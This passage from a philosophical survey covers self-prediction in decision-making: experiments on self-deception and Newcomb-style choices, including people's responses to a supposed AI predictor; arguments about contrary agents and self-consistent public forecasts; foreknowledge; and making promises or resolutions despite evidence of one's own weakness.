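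How long a person keeps an arm in cold water does not affect their life expectancy. The experiment was small, but tiredness or numbness cannot easily explain the result, because they would have affected both groups in the same way.

According to the news service, Tversky said the students deceived themselves into believing that they had not tried to influence the result. *Effort denial in self-deception* describes a similar experiment in which women changed how much pain they tolerated after learning that tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be. What they said about their effort implied the opposite of what they had done. The paper suggests that people are unsure how far they control such behaviour, and take advantage of this by changing it and then treating it as something that happened to them.

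Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, explain this by distinguishing observing from intervening. They argue that people can treat their own act as a sign only if the situation is vague enough for them to see the act as something they observed. They tested this in four experiments in which people tracked dots. Because the tasks differed from the cold-water one, the experiments support the general idea but do not directly replicate the cold-water result.

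The denials make it harder to cite the experiment in favour of the evidential rule. A student who admitted to herself that she was keeping her arm in to get evidence of a long life would see that the evidence was worthless. She can enjoy the good news only if she does not notice that she produced it. We would expect this if people accept, at least when they think about it clearly, that a sign they produce on purpose no longer indicates what it usually does.

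In their other experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Only one theory allowed students to imagine that by voting they could induce like-minded people to vote too. More students said they would vote after reading this theory, although a single vote had the same effect on the result under both. Neal thinks such reasoning is mistaken, and that someone who cared only about influencing the result of a large election should stay at home. He adds that most people have other motives for voting. Because the students only reported what they would do, the experiment does not show whether they would have voted.

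### People facing a predictor

Researchers have also presented the Newcomb problem itself to non-philosophers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier results and adds two experiments. In 1974, *Scientific American* received answers from 652 readers. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson tested 19 people in 1979. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested 40 in 1992, using an imaginary computer program as the predictor so that nobody would think the choice could affect the past.

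| Group | Number of people | Chose one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers | 652 | 74% |
| 1979 experiment | 19 | 89.5% |
| 1992 experiment | 40 | 65% |
| *Implicit Decision Theory*, first experiment | 99 | 84.8% |
| *Implicit Decision Theory*, second experiment | 92 | 33.7% |

The last two results come from almost the same story, in which a game show offers the participant $1,000 and has already paid her $1 million if its machine predicted that she would refuse. The second version added that the machine had collected its information before the show. It also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to work out what would happen if the machine was wrong. The researchers think the questions made more difference than the added detail, because they drew attention to the fact that the $1 million had already been paid or withheld. Both experiments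 excluded about 70% of their recruits, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, and they used different recruitment websites. Still, such a large change suggests that many people choose one box because they have not fully understood the set-up, not because they have a settled preference for evidential reasoning.

The same experiments tested Joyce's explanation of why the problem feels difficult. He thinks someone can sensibly take both boxes while wishing to learn that she had taken only one, since that would be better news. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning, unable to remember their choice. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. They may have wanted to hear they had chosen sensibly, but they did not separate good news from good choices as Joyce describes.

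Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four experiments with 1,305 people, most of them played for small sums. One box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing, supposedly depending on what an AI system had predicted. The system made no predictions, and participants received no information about its accuracy. In the first experiment, 41% of those given the AI story took only the uncertain box, compared with 26% of those who believed that a random wheel had determined its contents. In the second, 45% and 42% did so in two versions with AI, compared with 15.3% with a random device. Across both experiments, the AI story multiplied the odds of taking only the uncertain box by 3.39.

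Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI story led some people to reason evidentially, but their figures leave room for doubt. If the system is right with probability r, the evidential rule favours one box only when 3r is greater than 1 + 3(1 − r), that is, when r is above two-thirds. Participants in the second experiment estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box has an evidential value of $1.86 and two boxes have a value of $2.14, so the causal and evidential rules both favour taking two. Some participants must have given estimates above the average, but those who took one box did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took two. Naito and Shirado suggest that the one-boxers were more inclined to act as they expected themselves to act. The results with the random devices also show that some people give up the certain dollar when neither rule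 supports doing so.

The effect also occurred with human predictors. In a third experiment, 303 people read stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelance task. They made the choice that corresponds to taking one box 10.6% of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did.

In the last experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For half of them it always predicted one box, and their choices hardly changed. For the others it always predicted two boxes, and fewer of them took one box as the rounds went on. This shift raised the AI's overall accuracy from 50.7% to 59.2%. In the final round, 30.6% of the second group still took one box. Anyone in that group who had taken one box every time had already found it empty four times, so they had little reason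 to treat their choice as a sign that it was full.

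## What happens when an agent is told what she will do

Suppose Ruth hates being predictable and would give up the better job to prove her friend wrong. If he tells her whether she will accept the job, she will do the opposite, so his announcement can't be true, however well he knows her. But he can write "she will accept" on paper and keep it in his pocket. Ruth will then decide by thinking about the salary and the move, and she may do what he wrote.

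A *contrary agent* like Ruth can act against a prediction without hearing it in words. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes an insurer who turns a driver down because of his accident record. The driver realises that the insurer expects him to have another serious accident, so he drives more carefully and proves the insurer wrong.

### Scriven on secret predictions

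The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that some contrary agents could defeat secret predictions too. He imagined an agent who meets three conditions:

- she can carry out any of her options, and she chooses rationally;
- she cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about the difference between her best and worst options;
- she knows what information the predictor has, and she can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to make it.

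Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will accept. She can work this out as well as he can, and she declines. His information then implies something false, so it cannot all be true. Scriven concluded that if the information is true, it does not imply that she will choose any particular option. She could also make herself hard to predict by tossing a coin, but Scriven's argument does not rely on chance.

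Scriven argued that knowing an agent will defy a prediction does not necessarily make her easy to predict. If she has ten options, this knowledge rules out only the predicted one. If she has two, it does identify her choice, but anyone who uses it to make a second prediction is another predictor, whom she may also want to prove wrong. She cannot always prove both wrong, because an agent with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions.

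Another objection is that an agent could not defy a predictor who really knew everything about her. Scriven proposed testing this on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of being what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that Scriven has never defied such a predictor's answer is only 1 in 1,024.

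Scriven did not think this refuted determinism. The contrary agent's choice may have a cause, and we may be able to explain it afterwards. He denied only that determinism guarantees someone could have predicted it.

### The reply by Lewis and Richardson

David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, they point out that the predictor and the agent must both have time to finish their calculations. If the predictor cannot finish, his failure shows only that he needed more computing power, and an agent who cannot finish does not find out which prediction to defy.

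The predictor and the agent may not both be able to finish their calculations. To predict her choice, he has to work out the result of her calculation, and she is trying to reproduce his. Suppose each has to go through all the other's steps and then take one more. Then each can finish only if able to take more steps than the other, so at most one of them can finish. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the *Compatibility Premise*, and they see no reason to accept it.

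They think the premise is easy to overlook because two similar claims are true. For any agent, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict her, and for any predictor, there could be an agent with enough to evade him. These claims do not imply what Scriven wanted to show, that there could be an agent whom no predictor could predict.

Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem that certain formal systems, however much they are strengthened, will each contain a formula they cannot prove. But he acknowledged that the theorem does not identify a single formula that no system can prove. The comparison therefore fits the weaker conclusion, which Lewis and Richardson accept, that for every predictor there is some agent he cannot predict.

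Scriven could instead suppose that the agent may calculate for as long as she needs. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then do the same. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, neither the agent nor the predictor would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson do not think endless calculation is possible even in principle.

This reply is convincing for secret predictions, but it does not help Ruth's friend if he tells her his prediction, because she can then defy it without calculating anything. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish prediction by an observer outside the physical universe from prediction by a person or machine within it. Ruth does not react to an outside observer, so he could predict her even if nobody who might speak to her could.

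### Whether the prediction depends on the agent

Nesov also uses a contrary agent to argue that a prediction depends on the decision it is about. If a program learns that its output will be 5, it can output 6 instead. So a predictor who knows what such a program will do can stay right only by not telling the program.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that a correct prediction would force the program to obey. But not every agent is contrary. If Ruth were so suggestible that she did whatever her friend predicted, he could tell her either that she would accept or that she would decline, and he would be right. Her act would depend on his announcement, but either announcement would be true because of how she responds to him, so Nesov is right that a predictor has to take account of the agent's procedure.

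*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that is 99% accurate about what people will do when they have not seen its predictions. The researchers decide to show Bob the machine's prediction about him. If it gives a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he will not do it. If it gives a lower probability, he will. At least one of three assumptions must therefore be false:

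- there is a process that can accurately predict the result of any process;
- there is a process that always does something other than what it is predicted to do;
- someone can successfully run the second process on the first one's prediction about it.

In the *halting problem*, computer scientists reject the assumption about prediction and conclude that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Most people who think about a time traveller trying to kill his grandfather reject the assumption about rebellion and conclude that he cannot succeed. In Bob's case, giving up universal prediction is more natural, since nothing seems to prevent him from reading the machine's display and doing the opposite.

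The post calls its conclusion "deliberation limits prediction". Unlike the exclusion thesis, it also applies to other people's predictions about Bob. The post suggests that this limit need not worry us much, since it arises when a prediction affects what it predicts. The researchers could ask the machine what Bob would do if they showed him a figure of 70%, and it could answer correctly as long as they didn't tell him this second answer.

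Bob's case also raises a difficulty for Joyce, who thinks that "I am unlikely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, what he expects to do can affect how much he will enjoy each option.

### Announcing a probability

Ruth's friend might have more success if he announced a probability. Suppose that when he tells her she will accept with probability p, her chance of accepting becomes 1 − 0.8p. The more confident he sounds, the more she resists:

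| Probability he announces | Her chance of accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

An announcement is *self-consistent* if it matches the chance that results from it. Here that requires p = 1 − 0.8p, so 1.8p = 1 and the only solution is p ≈ 0.56. If he announces about 56%, her chance of accepting is also about 56%.

As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and the social scientist Herbert Simon answered him in 1954 by proving that a correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it.

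For a single probability, the proof is short. Let f(p) be the chance that Ruth accepts after hearing the figure p. Since f(p) always lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If f is *continuous*, meaning that small changes in the announcement never make her chance jump, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. Announcing that p is self-consistent because f(p) = p.

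This is weaker than a successful yes-or-no prediction. If the friend announced 56% to many people like Ruth, about 56% of them would accept. But he cannot tell Ruth whether she will accept, and neither accepting nor refusing would prove him wrong.

Scriven thought that a contrary agent could falsify such statistical predictions too. If someone predicts that she will do something r% of the time, she can do it (100 − r)% of the time. But her response then varies continuously with the prediction, and a prediction of 50% would be correct. To falsify every such prediction, she has to respond as Bob does, with a sudden change at 50%.

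Scriven also argued that real elections can involve such jumps. Suppose 52% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll, but 5% of the electorate would desert her if a poll showed her winning. She gets 47% if the pollster announces more than 50%, and 52% if he announces 50% or less, so no announcement is correct. If she started with 60% support, she would get 55% after a poll that showed her winning, so the pollster could correctly announce 55%.

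Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can deal with sudden jumps by choosing at random between announcements. Suppose Bob's machine tosses a coin to decide whether to display 49% or 51%, and Bob acts when he sees 49% but not when he sees 51%. The machine then displays 50% on average, and Bob acts half the time. Its forecasts would fail a test limited to the days when it displays 49%, because Bob acts on all of them, but they pass any test that treats such close figures alike. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn to make predictions that are accurate in this sense by watching how people respond. He also shows that such predictions may explain none of the variation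 in what people do, as with the machine's forecasts about Bob.

### When several announcements would be correct

If Ruth finds her friend's confidence encouraging, he may have more than one self-consistent announcement. Suppose she has a 20% chance of accepting if he announces 40% or less, and an 80% chance if he announces 60% or more. Between 40% and 60%, her chance rises by three percentage points for each point he adds.

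He would then be right whether he announced 20%, 50% or 80%. Announcing 80% instead of 20% would make Ruth four times as likely to accept. Even a perfect record with people like her would not show that he had merely described what they were going to do anyway.

The 50% announcement is more fragile than the others. If he says 51% by mistake, her chance becomes 53%. If he then corrects the figure to 53%, her chance becomes 59%, and correcting it again to 59% would raise her chance to 77%. Small errors around 20% or 80% don't grow, because they don't change her chance.

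Perdomo draws a more general lesson about what makes a forecast good. A forecaster who cares only about matching outcomes might announce 50%, which leaves Ruth's choice as uncertain as a coin toss. Announcing 20% or 80% could reduce his average error, but by steering her choice.

### MacKay on whether she should believe it

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, was more interested in whether an agent could *believe* a prediction about her choice. As Scriven describes his position, she could not, whoever made the prediction. Suppose a scientist correctly predicts that Ruth will accept, but she would decline if she believed the prediction. The scientist is right to believe it, but Ruth's believing it would make it false. MacKay held that an agent need not accept even a perfect prediction if its truth depends on her not believing it.

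His claim is plausible when the agent would defy the prediction, but there are other ways she might respond to "you will accept":

| Ruth's response | What she does if she believes it | What she does if she does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| She defies it | Declines | Accepts |
| She complies with it | Accepts | Declines |
| It makes no difference to her | Accepts | Accepts |

Suppose Ruth would do what was predicted if she believed the prediction, and would decline if she rejected it. Either way, she would turn out to be right. MacKay could say that she is not obliged to believe the prediction, but she would not be making a mistake if she did.

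If the prediction makes no difference to what she does, it is true whether or not she believes it. In an example from *Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021), someone can have either $1 or $100, and a reliable oracle tells her that she will take the $100. She should obviously take it, and the announcement gives her no reason to change her mind. If she has good evidence that the oracle is right, she should believe the prediction.

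MacKay's argument is stronger if the prediction is a complete description of Ruth's brain. If she came to believe it, her brain would change, and the description would no longer be exact. But the prediction "she will take the $100" is much less detailed, and it can remain true despite many changes in her brain.

### Price on a problem for Lewis

An infallible oracle could not give a contrary agent a yes-or-no answer. Scriven drew the same conclusion about God, who could know what such a person will do only if he kept it from her or took away her ability to defy it. Most people are not so contrary, and an oracle may tell them the result of their choice instead of the choice itself. Gallow calls information about a future event *foreknowledge* if the event causes the information, as when a time traveller reports what she has seen.

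Price objects that Lewis cannot consistently trust a crystal ball over a coin's known chances and also follow causal decision theory. He sharpens this objection with a pair of betting games. God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Satan, who has a reliable crystal ball, tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time.

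If she relies on the coin's even chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. If she relies on Satan's information, heads is worth $1 and tails is worth $49.50. In the first game she has to bet, so Satan has in effect told her that the coin will almost certainly land tails, and Lewis can tell her to bet on tails. In the second game she may also decline to bet, so Satan has told her only how the coin is likely to land if she bets. Under Lewis's causal rule, she cannot use probabilities that are conditional on her act. Price argues that she must then use the even chances and bet on heads.

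This leaves Lewis with three unattractive answers. If he recommends heads in both games, he ignores the crystal ball. If he recommends tails in both, he lets the agent's act count as evidence about the coin. If he recommends tails in the first and heads in the second, his advice depends on whether the agent could turn down free money, which she has no reason to do. Lewis called cases involving foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and said he had no firm views about them. Price thinks it is unsatisfactory for a causal theorist to set these cases aside, since some of them *are* Newcomb problems.

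### Gallow's defence of causal decision theory

Gallow thinks foreknowledge raises no new problem for causal decision theory but shows that Lewis's version needs correcting. Suppose an agent can pay $50 for a ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle tells her it will land tails. If the causal rule uses the coin's chances, her expected gain from buying the ticket is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and she should buy a ticket she knows will lose.

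Gallow blames this result on a mistake about what would happen if the agent bought the ticket. Suppose someone turns down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems true that if they had taken the bet, they would have won, even though the coin had only an even chance of landing heads when they declined. We hold the result fixed because the bet does not affect it. For the same reason, the agent who has heard the oracle should hold fixed that the coin will land tails. The ticket is then worth −$50, and she should not buy it.

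The same reasoning can answer Price's second game, if the agent may have credences about her own options. Suppose the coin lands heads half the time when she does not bet, and let b be her credence that she will bet. Her credence in tails is then

0.99b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.49b.

Tails is the better bet when this is above two-thirds, which happens when b is above about 0.34. The bet is free, so she should be almost certain that she will bet. The causal rule therefore favours tails in both games. Price would reject this solution because he thinks that an agent cannot predict her own choice while she is deliberating about it.

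In another of Price's games, the agent may take an opaque box, either alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight. A crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the opaque box, and heads for 99% of people who take both. Price would take one box. On Gallow's principle, the coin will land the same way whatever she takes, so taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off. This is the same dispute as in the original Newcomb problem, with a crystal ball in place of the predictor.

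Gallow finds the same dispute in a case about Christmas presents. The agent and her sister each have a present, and one holds a toy while the other holds coal. An oracle tells the agent that she will put a reindeer sticker on the one with the toy. Putting it on her own present would be good news, but it would not change what is inside. Gallow also imagines a brother who can see into the presents and watches his sister pay $90 to put the sticker on his, because she wants him to have the toy. He would see that she was wasting her money. A causal theorist should find this persuasive, but an evidential theorist can reply that the sister has to decide without knowing what her brother knows.

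In other cases of foreknowledge, as in Tereza's choice between Damascus and Aleppo, the best option depends on what the agent expects to do. For example, a poor man has to go into battle. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he does not. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Gallow argues that this prediction does not show that he should keep his money, because he may survive only *because* he buys the armour, much as Chrysippus's patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

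Suppose the man values his life at 100 and his savings at 10, and let c be his credence that he will buy the armour. If he does buy it, he will survive and lose his savings, which is worth 100. If he does not, he will survive anyway, and buying it would have given him only a 90% chance of surviving, which is worth 90. Buying is therefore worth

100c + 90(1 − c) = 90 + 10c.

Going without armour is worth 110 if that is what he does, because he survives and keeps his savings. If he is in fact going to buy the armour, going without it would have given him a 10% chance of surviving with his savings, which is worth 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. Going without is therefore worth

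20c + 110(1 − c) = 110 − 90c.

Buying is better if c is above 0.2, and going without is better if it is below. Gallow thinks the man should buy the armour whatever he expects to do, and considers it a fault in causal decision theory that its advice depends on the man's prediction. But the theory has the same fault without an oracle. If a fairy godmother left a cake in whichever city she expected Tereza to visit, the theory would favour whichever city Tereza thought she was more likely to choose.

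Gallow also considers an oracle that tells the agent she will take $1 when she could take $100. He thinks she should still take the $100. As she leans towards taking the $100, she gains evidence that the oracle is wrong or that she has misremembered what it said, so she should not treat the prophecy as settled while she deliberates. If she takes the $1 anyway, the oracle was right and she chose badly.

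Stern disagrees about a similar case. An oracle tells someone that her lungs will blacken, and smoking is almost the only thing that could blacken them. He thinks she may as well enjoy a cigarette, because she knows her lungs will blacken whatever she does. Gallow replies that she knows only that they will blacken. If they blacken because she smokes, they would have stayed healthy had she not smoked.

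Gallow's advice assumes that the agent can come to doubt the oracle. If she began with a credence of exactly 1 that she would take the $1, leaning towards the $100 could not lower it, because ordinary updating never reduces a credence of 1. Under the causal rule she should still take the $100, because it is worth $99 more to her, even though she is certain she will not.

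## Evidence of one's own weakness in promises, resolutions and plans

Many people have ordinary evidence that they will choose badly. A man who resolves to give up smoking may know that ex-smokers often needed eight or ten attempts, and a couple at their wedding may know the divorce rate. The exclusion thesis does not rule out using this evidence, because keeping a promise or a resolution depends on decisions they will make later. Philosophers disagree about how they should use it.

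### The problem of difficult action

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, argues that three plausible principles conflict in such cases:

- a person should not believe something if she has evidence that it is likely to be false;
- a decision is serious only if the person believes that she will carry it out;
- a promise is sincere only if the person believes that she will keep it.

Suppose the smoker has no special reason to think he will do better than other people. If he believes he will never smoke again, he goes against his evidence. If he expects to relapse, he cannot honestly tell his family he has given up, and it makes little sense to move his restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. A bride faces the same difficulty, even if her marriage is more likely to last than not. Someone who thinks a train has a 66% chance of being on time cannot sincerely say "It will be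 on time". Marušić thinks a 66% chance of staying married is not enough for a sincere vow either, because "I promise to stay with you" means the same as "I will stay with you, I promise".

Marušić considers several solutions. One is that the smoker's decision gives him practical knowledge that he will stop. But evidence can undermine even knowledge that does not rest on evidence. For example, someone who does a long calculation correctly does not know the answer if she has learned that she often makes mistakes in such calculations. Another solution is that the smoker intends to stop without believing that he will. Marušić replies that the smoker would then have to express his state of mind by saying "I will stop, but it is likely that I won't", which sounds irrational.

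A stricter response is that people should not make promises or resolutions they will probably break. Marušić objects that this would rule out many of the most important ones, such as a promise to care for one's parents when they are old. It also doesn't help people who have already made them, since a groom who learns the divorce rate at the altar should not walk out. And it makes the decision to commit depend on evidence alone, although a person can have excellent reasons to do something she is unlikely to manage.

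Marušić's own solution is to give up the principle about evidence when an act is up to the person herself, meaning that she would fail only if she stopped trying. The smoker will not smoke as long as he keeps trying not to, so he may settle what he will do by considering his reasons for stopping. If those reasons justify the decision, he may also believe he will succeed. His doctor cannot make the decision for him, so she should go by the statistics. Unlike Velleman's account of epistemic freedom, this solution does not require the smoker's decision to give him good evidence of success. Marušić thinks freedom cannot depend on such evidence, because people have a duty to be truthful and faithful even when they are likely to fail.

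He wants the smoker to take the statistics into account. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he returns to the example of a marathon with an entry lottery. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of running if she wins a place. Since running is up to her once she has a place, she should take the figure as a measure of how difficult it will be, ask whether it is worth the effort, and train hard. If she used the figure to predict whether she would run, she would show something like *bad faith*, the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's term for deceiving oneself about one's own freedom.

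### Whether a measure of difficulty is enough

Vavova objects that this advice leads to poor planning. An act can be difficult because it takes a lot of effort or because one is likely to fail at it. She would find it hard to move a heavy dresser, for example, but she is sure she could. If Marušić means that the smoker should consider how likely he is to fail, Marušić is bringing back the prediction he wanted to avoid. If he means only that the smoker should consider the effort, the smoker may not take enough precautions.

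Suppose a gambler can pay 5 for a scheme that bars him from casinos. Giving up gambling is worth 100 to him, and his chance of success is 30% without the scheme and 70% with it. The scheme adds 0.4 × 100 = 40 to his expected utility, so he should pay for it. But if he believes he will succeed either way, the scheme only saves him effort, and if he values that at 2, he will not pay. Vavova imagines a gambler who decides to rely on hard work because he does not want to lose his friends at the casino. She would like to shake him and tell him that he will fail.

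Marušić concedes that people sometimes have to take an observer's view of themselves when they choose precautions. Vavova replies that if this view denies a person's agency, it does so even when taking it is wise. Precautions also change the evidence. If they raised the gambler's chance of success to 95%, he could expect to succeed without believing against his evidence. Marušić's argument then applies only to people who have taken every sensible precaution and are still likely to fail.

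Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, doubts that predicting one's own conduct denies one's agency. In his example, a woman would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel. She thinks she cannot settle now that she will be kind, because she would abandon any such resolution once they were talking. She can still accept that she would be responsible for what she said.

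White also denies that a person who relies on such predictions must give too little weight to her reasons for acting. He imagines a criminal called Green standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he went in to confess, he would probably walk out without a word. Suppose confessing is worth 100, walking out without confessing is worth −1, and he has a one in ten chance of confessing if he goes in. The prediction doesn't reduce the value of confessing, so going in has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1, and he should go in.

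### Promising to try and hoping to succeed

A person who doubts she will keep a promise could instead promise to try. Marušić told Marshall that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" rings hollow. Someone whose train may be late can sensibly promise to try to arrive by two o'clock, but nothing can prevent a person from being faithful. If trying includes resisting temptation, a person who doubts herself is likely to fail at that too. Otherwise, she has promised very little.

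D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, defend promises to try because someone who makes one warns other people to make other plans, instead of inviting them to rely on her as she would with an outright promise. In one of their examples, a piano teacher demands that a student promise to practise for three hours every day until a recital. Nothing would prevent her from doing so, but she knows that her willpower is limited and that she has other commitments. If she promises only to try, she is honest with her teacher, and he is less likely to be embarrassed at the recital.

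Marušić's main example of a justified promise against the evidence is a woman who promises to wait for a lover who is going to war. D'Cruz and Kalef reply that she may have reason to think she differs from the many people who break such promises, perhaps because she has a better plan for keeping hers. Her promise then does not go against her evidence, but if she has no such reason, she is wrong to let him rely on it. They allow exceptions, such as a parent who promises to catch a child because the child will not otherwise jump from a burning building. This example shows that the stakes can justify making a promise, but not that the parent should believe she will catch the child.

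D'Cruz and Kalef do not apply the same standard to resolutions, because nobody else needs to rely on them. That seems right, but it does not tell the smoker what to believe when he resolves to stop. Rioux, in *Hope*, suggests that he can make a serious decision while only hoping to carry it out. Her example is Betsy, who has repeatedly failed to become athletic and has now decided to run a marathon. Betsy has decided to do more than try, because it would be irrational for her to skip registration or to enter a bicycle race on the same day. Yet she has no belief either way about whether she will run.

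According to Rioux, hoping in this way means wanting something, believing it possible but not certain, and keeping one's attention on the possibility. Without overestimating her chances, Betsy thinks about how she could succeed rather than about her past failures, so she looks for new methods, such as running with a partner or hiring a coach.

Marušić argues that someone who intends to do something but doubts that she will do it cannot plan coherently, since she cannot act as if she will do it or as if she will not. Rioux replies that she can prepare for both outcomes. Someone training for a race, for example, may save some money for next year's race, as long as she can still afford a coach for this one. Rioux thinks that people who believe they will succeed are worse at planning. For example, someone who is sure he will give up coffee may see no point in getting rid of his espresso machine.

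Hope therefore seems a better attitude than belief for the smoker and the gambler, but it is less suitable for a wedding. A groom who says he hopes to stay with his bride gives her the same grounds for complaint as one who promises to try, and D'Cruz and Kalef accept that people do not tolerate hedging in wedding vows. If a couple cannot honestly say anything weaker, they still face Marušić's problem.

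### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a man who has to decide whether to make a commitment in the first place. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He could accept and write the review, but if he accepts he will keep putting it off and never write it. Suppose the possible outcomes have these values:

| What happens | Value |
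|---|---|
| He accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| He declines, and the editor asks someone else | 6 |
| He accepts and does not write it | 0 |

*Possibilists* hold that what a person ought to do depends on the best course of action she could carry out. They think Procrastinate should accept, because he could then write the review. *Actualists* hold that it depends on what she would actually do. They think he should decline, because accepting would lead to the worst outcome.

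Possibilists can say that if Procrastinate may decline, his laziness excuses him from something that a more conscientious person would have to do. White quotes a similar point from the philosopher David Enoch, that "but I'm not gonna" is no answer when someone tells a bystander that he ought to save a drowning child. Actualists can reply that if Procrastinate accepts, the editor will get no review, and that this matters more than whether he deserves to be let off. They can agree that he ought to accept and write the review, but add that he also needs to know how to answer the editor if he is not going to write it.

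According to White, a person's reasons to act plausibly do not depend on what she is willing to do now, but they could still depend on what she would be willing to do later. This helps to explain the difference between Procrastinate and the bystander. The bystander is refusing to do something he could do at once, whereas Procrastinate is predicting how he will behave over the coming weeks. If Procrastinate could write the review on the spot, his prediction would be no better an excuse than the bystander's unwillingness.

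The dispute between actualists and possibilists is mainly about what Procrastinate ought to do given the facts, including the fact that he would not write the review. But he has only evidence about whether he would write it. If p is his credence that he would write the review after accepting, then accepting is worth 10p, which is more than 6 only if p is above 0.6. This calculation treats his later decisions like any other uncertain event.

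Marušić thinks Procrastinate may promise to write the review if he takes his record seriously when he plans how to write it, and so comes to believe that he will write it. D'Cruz and Kalef find this too lenient. They say he may resolve to write the review but should not promise to, because an editor who relied on his promise and later learned of his record would have a right to complain.

### White's rule about exploiting one's faults

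White agrees that people may settle for second best because they expect to fail. The woman who expects to be cruel to her mother on the phone should probably email her instead. But he thinks calculations of expected value allow people to settle too often.

In his main example, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray this one sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress a popular group. Suppose that telling the secret does 10 units of harm, that the popularity Pierre gains by telling it now is worth 1, and that if he keeps quiet for now, he has a 95% chance of telling it later with no benefit to anyone. Telling it now is worth −10 + 1 = −9 and keeping quiet is worth 0.95 × (−10) = −9.5, so by this calculation telling it now is better.

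White thinks Pierre is giving in to temptation and making excuses for it. The problem would remain if he told the secret to cheer somebody up, so it is not just that he is selfish. It can also arise when nobody else suffers, as when a man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet orders pizza because he expects to abandon the diet soon.

According to White's *anti-opportunism constraint*, a person who expects to fail may choose a second-best course only for reasons that would not count against the best one. Pierre's wish to be popular does count against keeping the secret for good, and his duty to his friend outweighs it. He may not bring it back into the calculation because he expects to neglect that duty. Without it, he should keep quiet:

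| | Tell the secret now | Keep quiet for now |
|---|---|---|
| Counting Pierre's popularity | −9 | −9.5 |
| Leaving out his popularity | −10 | −9.5 |
| Leaving it out, if telling later would do twice the harm | −10 | −19 |

In the last row's variant, Pierre expects that if he doesn't tell the secret now, he will tell it later, when it would do more damage to his friend's reputation. White thinks Pierre could then be justified in telling it now. The constraint allows Pierre to act to protect his friend's reputation because that is also a reason to keep the secret for good.

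The constraint also limits the reasons for which Procrastinate may decline. He may decline so that the editor can get a review from someone else, because the editor's need for a review is equally a reason to write one. But he may not decline just to keep his weekends free if the review would have been worth the lost weekends.

A person can also hedge against her own failure without breaking this rule. Patty has decided to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes, because it will save her $10 if she relapses. The rule allows this because saving money does not conflict with giving up, but having the cigarettes to hand makes them harder to resist. White calls throwing them away an *agency-supporting act*, and suggests that Patty should perhaps ignore or discount the money this would cost her if she relapsed.

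He is unsure whether this needs a separate rule, since expected value may already explain it. If quitting is worth $10,000 to Patty and keeping the packet lowers her chance of success by one percentage point, she loses $100 in expected value to save at most $10. Keeping an expensive ashtray would be more reasonable, because it would not tempt her to smoke. Betsy's savings for next year's race are like the ashtray, as long as they do not interfere with her training.

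### Two views of the future that disagree

Hieronymi thinks such cases go wrong because a person's evidence and her reasons for acting lead to different views of her future. Procrastinate's record leads him to expect that he will not write the review. His reasons for writing it, if he decided on them, would lead him to a view of his future in which he does. The two views agree when people are certain of doing what they think they should do, but Procrastinate's cannot both be right. Someone with strong evidence both for and against a suspect's guilt can suspend judgement, but Procrastinate cannot put off his decision forever.

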